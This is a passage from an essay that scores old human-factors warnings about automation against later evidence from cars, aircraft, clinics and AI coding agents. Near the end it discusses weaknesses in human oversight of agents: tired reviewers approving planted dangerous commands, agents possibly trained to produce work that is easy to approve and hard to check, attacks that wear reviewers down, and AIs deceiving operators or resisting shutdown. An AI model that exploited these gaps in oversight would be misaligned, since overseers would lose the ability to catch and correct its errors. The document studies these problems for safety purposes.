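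Automation bias can make individual readers miss cancers even while screening as a whole misses no more than before, because the total depends on how many errors the automation prevents as well as how many it causes. Suppose a country has 1,000 crashes a year, and a new system prevents 300 of them but causes 100 others. Someone who predicted exactly how those 100 would happen would be right about the mechanism, but wrong if they concluded that crashes would increase, because the total would fall to 800. If the system prevented only 80 crashes, the mechanism would be the same but the total would rise to 1,020.

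In mammography, for example, older software brought no clear benefit in Lehman's study of US radiologists, but newer programs did better in Sweden and Germany. The newer programs were more accurate, and hospitals used them differently, for instance to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Radiologists probably hadn't become less prone to automation bias.

The early researchers knew a lot about human attention and memory, which helped them predict the errors that automation would cause. To predict the errors it would prevent, they would have needed to know how good future machines would be and how often people would fail at the same task without them. Accident reports also gave them a one-sided view, because investigators write at length about crews misled by automation but usually don't investigate flights where automation prevented an accident.

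Wiener and Curry's distinction between automating control and automating monitoring helps explain where the benefits appeared. Emergency braking and ground proximity warnings detect danger while a person stays in control. They leave the person's job mostly unchanged, so they cause less of the inattention and loss of skill that the researchers feared. Lane centring takes over part of the job, and its benefits are much less clear. This pattern isn't reliable. The first Epic sepsis model also automated monitoring, and it mostly produced false alarms. Waymo automates control and appears to be very safe, though its cars don't need a passenger to catch their mistakes.

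Pessimism about the overall effect of automation is sometimes justified. Experiments have often found that people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone. But it is a mistake to infer the overall effect from a list of correct warnings.

### Whether people would stay in charge

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that there would "always be a substantial human involvement with automated systems". Her reasons were that some parts of a job would cost more to automate than they were worth, and that the public wouldn't accept high-risk systems with no human component.

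Driverless taxis are a hard test of the second reason, because a car can kill its passengers or a passer-by, yet many people are willing to ride in them. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 US cities by September 2026, and that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the company gave about 1.5 million rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier.

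Acceptance can be fragile, though. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business the next year.

People also still help the cars remotely. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about this work in 2026 and describes remote staff who give approvals or clarifications when a vehicle meets a confusing situation. Waymo (2026) said it had about 70 such people on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. In California, these staff helped about 162,000 times in the third quarter of 2026, which is about four times per 100 rides, or once every 200 miles.

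This arrangement fits Bainbridge's first reason well. Having a person answer an occasional odd question is probably cheaper than programming the car for every strange situation. The arrangement also avoids part of the problem she described, because the car requests help, so a person doesn't have to notice that it needs some. The remote worker still has to understand an unfamiliar scene, but Waymo says the worker gives advice while the car drives.

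Whether one person for 43 cars counts as "substantial" is a matter of opinion. Bainbridge quoted colleagues who said automated systems need people for maintenance and improvement, among other things. If that work counts, her claim is almost impossible to refute. But she may have meant only the people who operate the system from moment to moment, and driverless taxis have already removed most of them.

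Wiener and Curry made more specific predictions about pilots. They did not rule out an airliner without a crew on technical grounds, but they expected it to be socially and politically unacceptable "as far into the future as we can see". They also predicted that pilots would always make the big decisions of a flight, such as how to avoid bad weather or where to divert. Their reasons were the complexity and cost of the software, legal liability and social pressure.

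Both predictions have held for airliners for more than 45 years. Airliners still carry at least two pilots, and in 2025 the European Union's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody had shown that leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise would be as safe as having two. Smaller aircraft show that the technical obstacles have become less important. Wiener and Curry's main example of a decision for the captain was choosing another airport, which depends on weather, runway length, terrain and other factors. Some small aircraft now have an emergency system that chooses an airport and lands there. In December 2025, one of these systems landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The operator said the two pilots were conscious and chose to let the system continue.

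Bainbridge expected computers to support people's decisions by advising them, catching their errors or helping when they were busy. With coding agents, these roles are almost reversed. The agent makes most of the detailed decisions, while the programmer sets the goal, gives advice along the way and reviews the result. People are still heavily involved, but less so in each task. For example, Anthropic's staff intervened less often in each session during the last months of 2025. Public fear is unlikely to preserve the human role, since few people know or care who wrote the code in an ordinary app. The role will probably last as long as reviewing the agent's work catches enough mistakes to be worth paying for, or as long as someone has to take responsibility for those mistakes.

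### How long full automation takes

Casner, Hutchins and Norman expected full automation to take decades to reach most of the public. Elon Musk and Ford were far more optimistic in 2016. Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and Ford planned to have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021, but neither happened on time.

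The human factors researchers did better than the executives, but it is too early to judge their own forecast. In February 2026, Waymo's cars were driving just over four million miles a week, or roughly one in every 16,000 miles that Americans drive. If that share grew by 50% a year, like the company's rides in California, it would take about 22 years to reach half of all driving. If it doubled every year, it would take about 13 years and reach half around 2039, more than two decades after the forecast.

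Growth could also slow. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. These figures include the division's other businesses, but they suggest that rapid expansion still depends on investors' willingness to fund losses. However, other companies also run driverless taxis, and if a carmaker managed to sell driverless cars to the public, they could spread much faster than a taxi fleet grows.

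### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-deck automation may have passed its best point by 1980 (Wiener and Curry) | Net | Not borne out for safety |
| Partly automated cars will have a new kind of accident "in significant numbers" (Casner, Hutchins and Norman) | Size | Partly borne out |
| Reductions in other accidents might outweigh the new ones (Casner, Hutchins and Norman) | Net | Partly borne out |
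| The accidents that remain will tend to be big ones (Norman) | Size | Untestable so far |
| Fully automated cars will have dramatically fewer accidents (Norman) | Net | Partly borne out |
| People will always be substantially involved in automated systems (Bainbridge) | Existence | Partly borne out |
| The big decisions of a flight will stay with the pilot (Wiener and Curry) | Existence | Borne out so far for airliners |
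| Full automation will take decades to reach most of the public (Casner, Hutchins and Norman) | Size | Untestable so far |

The Autopilot and BlueCruise investigations showed that the new kind of accident exists. The forecast gets only partial credit because it didn't say how many accidents would be "significant", and nobody has a reliable count for all makes of car.

Norman's forecast about full automation would deserve full credit if Waymo's results also held on motorways, in snow and for other companies' cars.

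## How far the record supports trusting today's warnings

Forty-three predictions now have a verdict. The table groups them by kind and gives a verdict for each setting where there is evidence. Evidence is strong if it comes from several field studies or a long record of ordinary use, moderate if from one good field study or consistent experiments, and weak if from small or indirect studies. "Cases" means the verdict relies on a few clear incidents.

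The entry on Bainbridge's claim about monitoring goes beyond the earlier scores because an experiment by Anthropic, described below, now partly supports the claim for AI agents.

| Claim | Author and year | Kind | Verdict by setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators stop monitoring a system that has long worked well | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | Cars: borne out. AI agents: partly | Strong for cars |
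| Drivers with less to do turn to other activities | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016 | Existence | Cars: borne out | Strong |
| People follow wrong advice despite better information | Skitka, late 1990s | Existence | Clinics, LLM assistants: borne out | Strong |
| People miss what the aid doesn't flag | Skitka, late 1990s | Existence | Clinics: partly | Moderate |
| People ignore alarms that have often been false | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Existence | Clinics: borne out | Strong |
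| Drivers will be confused about what the car is handling | Martens and van den Beukel, 2013 | Existence | Cars: borne out. LLM assistants: untestable so far | Moderate |
| People who have been monitoring need time before taking over well | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | Cars: partly. LLM assistants: untestable so far | Moderate |
| Automatic control can hide a growing fault | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | Aircraft: borne out | Cases |
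| Failures catch drivers "even more unaware" | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016 | Existence | Cars: borne out | Cases |
| Well-learned manual skill declines | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Existence | Aircraft: partly | Moderate |
| People forget knowledge they no longer use | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | Accounting: borne out | Cases |
| Later generations lack the first supervisors' skills | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | LLM assistants: partly. Clinics: no clear sign | Weak |
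| People stay substantially involved | Bainbridge, 1983 | Existence | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| Pilots keep the big decisions | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Existence | Airliners: borne out so far | Strong |
| Intermediate reliability is insidious | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Condition | Cars: partly | Weak |
| Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias | Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Condition | Clinics: partly | Moderate |
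| Checking a machine that decides better is "impossible" | Bainbridge, 1983 | Condition | Clinics: partly | Moderate |
| Alarms multiply until they overload people | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Condition | Clinics: partly | Moderate |
| Most alarms are false when danger is rare | Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997 | Condition | Clinics: borne out | Strong |
| False alarms are the common cause of disuse | Parasuraman and Riley, 1997 | Condition | Clinics: partly | Moderate |
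| Workload affects use of automation | Parasuraman and Riley, 1997 | Condition | Laboratory: partly. Clinics: no effect found | Weak |
| More modes are harder to track | Sarter and Woods, 1993 | Condition | Cars: partly | Weak |
| Mode error matters less in driving | Banks and Stanton, 2015 | Condition | Cars: untestable so far | None |
| Hurried operators act on minimum information | Bainbridge, 1983 | Condition | Cars: partly | Weak |
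| More automation slows recovery | Endsley and Kiris, 1995 | Condition | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| Fine control and timing fade most | Bainbridge, 1983 | Condition | Aircraft: partly | Weak |
| Thinking skills fade more than manual ones | Casner and colleagues, 2014 | Condition | Aircraft: untestable so far | None |
| Effective watching lasts about half an hour | Bainbridge, 1983 | Size | Laboratory, simulators: partly | Moderate |
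| New accidents come "in significant numbers" | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016 | Size | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| The remaining accidents are big ones | Norman, 2014 | Size | Cars: untestable so far | None |
| Full automation takes decades to reach most people | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016 | Size | Cars: untestable so far | None |
| Recording readings doesn't make people notice them | Bainbridge, 1983 | Remedy | Cars: borne out | Moderate |
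| An automatic alarm has to do the watching | Bainbridge, 1983 | Remedy | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| Computers must decide by methods people can follow | Bainbridge, 1983 | Remedy | Clinics, LLM assistants: untestable so far | None |
| Teaching people about automation bias reduces wrong compliance | Skitka, late 1990s | Remedy | Laboratory: partly | Weak |
| Realistic practice reduces mode errors | Sarter and Woods, 1993 | Remedy | Cars: partly | Weak |
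| Clearer displays reduce mode errors | Sarter and Woods, 1993 | Remedy | Cars: untestable so far | None |
| Failures that take seconds need an automatic response | Bainbridge, 1983 | Remedy | Cars: borne out | Strong |
| Regular hands-on practice maintains skill | Bainbridge, 1983 | Remedy | Aircraft: partly. Clinics: doubtful | Weak |
| Airliners had passed the best level of automation by 1980 | Wiener and Curry, 1980 | Net | Airliners: not borne out for safety | Strong |
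| Fewer accidents of other kinds might outweigh the new ones | Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016 | Net | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| Fully automated cars crash dramatically less | Norman, 2014 | Net | Cars: partly | Moderate |
| An alarm helps only if false alarms are fairly rare | Sorkin and Woods, 1985 | Net | Clinics: untestable so far | None |

### Rough hit rates

Laplace's rule of succession uses a record like this to estimate the chance that the next claim of the same kind will prove correct. If k of n testable claims proved correct, the estimate is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that a tiny sample can't produce an estimate of 0% or 100%.

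The strict rate below counts only claims that the evidence fully confirmed, while the generous rate also counts partial successes. Each claim is counted once, under its best-supported verdict, and both rates exclude untestable claims.

| Kind | Borne out | Partly | Not borne out | Strict rate | Generous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 9 | 5 | 0 | (9 + 1) ÷ (14 + 2) = 63% | (14 + 1) ÷ (14 + 2) = 94% |
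| Condition | 1 | 10 | 0 | (1 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2) = 15% | (11 + 1) ÷ (11 + 2) = 92% |
| Size | 0 | 2 | 0 | (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25% | (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75% |
| Remedy | 2 | 4 | 0 | (2 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 38% | (6 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2) = 88% |
| Net | 0 | 2 | 1 | (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20% | (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 60% |

Existence claims did best, as expected. Condition claims scored 15%, but the other 85% weren't necessarily false. Many got only partial credit because nobody had tested them outside simulators or small studies, and better evidence could raise or lower their scores.

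Only one of the 36 testable predictions failed outright, in part because many of them were vague. A prediction without a number or a date can nearly always be rated "partly" correct.

The net rate is almost no guide to the accuracy of pessimistic forecasts, because two of the three testable net claims were hopeful ones about cars. The third, Wiener and Curry's suggestion about airliners, was pessimistic and proved wrong. With none correct out of one, the rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or 33%, compared with 50% when there is no record at all.

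The rule also assumes that the claims are independent, but three papers supplied 26 of the 43, and Bainbridge's alone supplied 15. An author who is right about one basic point will be right about whatever follows from it. For example, three of the existence claims are that operators stop monitoring, that drivers turn to other activities and that failures then catch them unaware. These are nearly the same claim, and the San Antonio crash is evidence for all three. Counting them as one leaves seven of 12 borne out, and the strict rate falls to 8 ÷ 14, or 57%.

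Even if all 14 existence claims were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate, under the rule's own assumptions, would run from about 38% to 84%. For net claims, it would run from about 1% to 60%. The sample also wasn't random. It came from papers that became famous partly because later accidents resembled what they described, so the real rates are probably lower. Another scorer might also have split the same sentences into different claims.

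The percentages are therefore a starting point at best. They support trusting a warning that a problem will occur more than a warning about how bad it will be, and direct evidence should replace them where it exists.

### People who oversee AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues summarize their warning as "Oversight degrades the overseer." This combines two claims from the old record, that people check a working system less over time and that they lose abilities they don't use. Evidence from cars fully confirmed the first, but the evidence on the second is mixed. The old record therefore suggests that both problems will probably appear among people who oversee agents, but it gives little idea of how quickly they will develop or how bad they will be.

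Some direct evidence comes from programmers who review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during about seven months of 2025. The reviewers approved 30.1% of these requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They also wrote fewer comments, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

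Yu and colleagues found that as reviewers gained experience, they approved more agent code and commented less. The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason for their trust would approve more without inspecting less. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection. Reviewers comment mostly when something needs fixing, so better code would by itself bring more approvals and fewer comments. The main agents all received updates that year, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't tell whether reviewers approved more bad code.

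Measuring that requires planting errors, as Anthropic did in a coding study described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is the best evidence for the warning so far, but it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake. People who click fastest may also see the most requests, so part of the fall may occur because they make up more of the later responses. Anthropic also used the results to promote an automated check that replaces most of these requests.

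The result also suggests that the decline during sessions is the smaller part of the problem. The catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points, but testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. Long sessions can't explain those early misses, though the testers may have picked up the habit in their ordinary work.

People also check some things more carefully than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a plan leaves more room for reasonable disagreement, but users who had stopped paying attention altogether wouldn't reject that many plans. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly concludes that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing, based on earlier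 Anthropic data in which experienced users approved more automatically but also interrupted more. That is a fair objection to the strongest version of the warning, although interrupting an agent more often doesn't necessarily mean catching more of its errors.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference makes the user's job harder, but doesn't show that people can't learn it. The drivers in the month-long Volvo study did adapt, but by disengaging more.

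We can be very confident that people will check agents less as they get used to them. It is less certain that using agents will weaken people's ability to check them, because nobody has followed the same supervisors for years and tested them without the agent.

### Trainees who learn medicine with AI

Medical educators call the failure to learn a skill in the first place "never-skilling". BMJ's *Don’t let AI steal your first thought* (2026) illustrates the worry with chest pain. In a study of 42.6 million US emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. A doctor must therefore start with a list of possible causes, called a differential. If AI writes the list every time, trainees get no practice at it, and the skill "may never fully develop".

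This is an existence claim that applies only if AI goes first every time. The most similar entry in the table is Bainbridge's concern about later generations, which is only partly borne out. Both involve the same mechanism, which the trials with software engineers and Turkish pupils support. But trainee doctors have supervisors who question them, and they learn over years rather than in one task or a few lessons.

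There is little direct evidence. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that few data exist and that studies often seem to contradict each other. Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical college, told Cottingham that there is no clean comparison because "the research hasn't actually been done yet".

*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies that appear to conflict. One of them, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), followed 372 medical students through 12 months of supervised hospital training with AI diagnostic tools. Students who participated more in AI-assisted diagnosis showed larger gains in critical thinking. But the students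 rated themselves in surveys, and keen students may both use the tools more and develop faster.

In the other study, a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues, 111 students who hadn't begun clinical training answered 25 exam questions. Some worked without AI, some received correct explanations from an LLM, and some received convincing but wrong ones. Correct explanations didn't improve the students' accuracy, but wrong ones reduced it. Students who received wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right.

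Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference. The studies also measured different things, and neither tested whether students could reason without AI afterwards. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* did not test this either. In that trial, students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone, an encouraging exception to the usual finding that people add little to a machine that outperforms them. However, the Turkish pupils' gains disappeared once they had to work without the chatbot.

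Some trainees may avoid the problem by habit. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, found that they commonly worked out their own diagnoses before using AI to challenge them. They therefore don't meet the condition in the BMJ warning, but they had already finished medical school and were describing their own behaviour.

Two proposals would require that order. *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they are competent in the basics. Nan Liu of the Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore, whom Cottingham also interviewed, wants students to show that they can reason independently and then practise finding AI's errors. Neither proposal would help an experienced doctor who meets an unfamiliar condition, and *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that such a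 doctor may be close to a beginner in that area.

Ong and colleagues recall a well-known precedent for discounting warnings like this one. In the 1960s, people feared that calculators would ruin children's mathematics, but the fear proved unfounded because schools adapted. The main reason to doubt the comparison, which they also mention, is that AI is taking over judgement and interpretation, the skills schools turned to once calculators did the arithmetic.

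The record supports expecting some trainees to learn less when AI does their thinking for them. It doesn't support a forecast that most new doctors will be unable to reason without AI, because there is no good evidence that the effect is that large.

### Laws that require a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some police work, so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers under the Act must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs and override them. They object that governance frameworks "say little about whether overseers can realistically meet these requirements".

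Ben Green of the University of Michigan reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argued in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable.

A law of this kind is a remedy claim, because its drafters expect a human overseer to reduce harm. Its critics expect the remedy to fall short, and the old record mostly supports them. Five of the six testable remedy claims were predictions that something would help. Evidence fully supported one of them and partly supported four, so the estimated chance that the next such claim will be fully supported is (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2), or 29%. The fully supported claim was about the automatic response to sudden failures, which doesn't rely on a person. In the sixth claim, Bainbridge correctly doubted that making operators record their readings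 would help.

Parts of Article 14 resemble remedies that researchers have tried. The article calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but teaching Skitka's students about this bias only partly helped. For some uses of biometric identification, the Act requires two people to verify a match separately. Adding a second crew member didn't help in Skitka's experiment, but separate checks should work better than two people relying on each other.

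Hardly any direct evidence exists about Article 14. The Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The closest evidence comes from older systems. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Poland dropped the system in 2019. The low rate suggests the clerks weren't much of a check, though it doesn't show how many of the software's decisions were wrong.

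Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, illustrate Green's worry about false reassurance, apparently without meaning to. They work at the bank Santander's AI lab and propose a procedure for deciding which jobs to automate. It gives a warning when automated tasks take up at least 80% of the time in a process, unless regulation requires a human in the loop somewhere in that process. In their example of a loan process, automated tasks take up exactly 80% of the time, but a legally required human role in underwriting cancels the warning, regardless of how many bad decisions that person would catch. This is a research proposal, not the bank's policy, so it shows only how easily an organisation could treat a person's presence as proof of protection.

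The claim that human oversight protects people "less than intended" is still modest, because a person who catches one error in seven provides some protection, and a legal duty can also ensure that somebody has the authority to stop a system. Green makes the stronger suggestion that a human check may do more harm than good by encouraging the use of bad algorithms. To test that, researchers would need to know which systems organisations would have rejected if the law hadn't offered them a human check. The modest claim is probably right unless regulators ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, for instance from tests with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

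### Differences between the old systems and the new

An airline pilot could fly with much the same autopilot for years, but coding agents change every few months, and the supervisor's job can change just as quickly. In August 2026, a week after publishing its experiment, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Many users therefore no longer see most of the requests the testers had readily approved. A warning about those requests could be correct but soon stop mattering. Rapid change most affects claims about the size of a problem, because a measured error rate may describe a product that nobody uses any more.

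LLMs are also fluent and can attempt almost any task. A wrong answer from one can read exactly like a right one, whereas a broken gauge often looks broken. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly faulty and sometimes faulty in a way the available checks didn't detect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident. This suggests that the old warnings may understate how hard it is to supervise an LLM.

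Pilots and nuclear operators had long training and regular tests, while anyone can start using a chatbot without training. This should make errors more common among chatbot users, though perhaps by less than the gap in training suggests, because expertise and training gave only limited protection against automation bias. The stakes are also usually lower, since a mistake in an office often wastes an hour rather than endangering lives.

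A decline in human checking matters less when the system is better than the person checking it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A warning that human oversight will decay could therefore be accurate even while safety improves. But these commands were clearly dangerous, and a person might add more when the danger depends on something only they know, such as which database the customers are using. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

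Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger with no real counterpart in the old record, because autopilots never changed to suit inattentive pilots. Developers often train models on signs of users' approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could produce agents whose work is easy to approve and hard to check. This is plausible, but they present it as a possibility. Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue and their tendency to approve what is easy to skim. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

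### Warnings of a different kind

The record gives little guidance on whether AI systems will act against the people who operate them. The early researchers studied machines that failed because a part broke, a sensor iced over or a designer overlooked something. None of the 43 claims concerns a machine that deceives its operator or resists being switched off. With no claims to count, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50%, which is just the rule's starting assumption.

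People therefore have to judge these warnings on evidence about AI systems themselves, such as tests of whether agents hide their failures, rather than on Bainbridge's accuracy about human attention or Wiener and Curry's mistake about airliners.

The old record is relevant to one part of the problem, how well a human safeguard would work. If a plan for controlling a dangerous system relies on a person to read and approve each action, the planners should expect that person to miss a lot. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though nobody had tried to disguise them.
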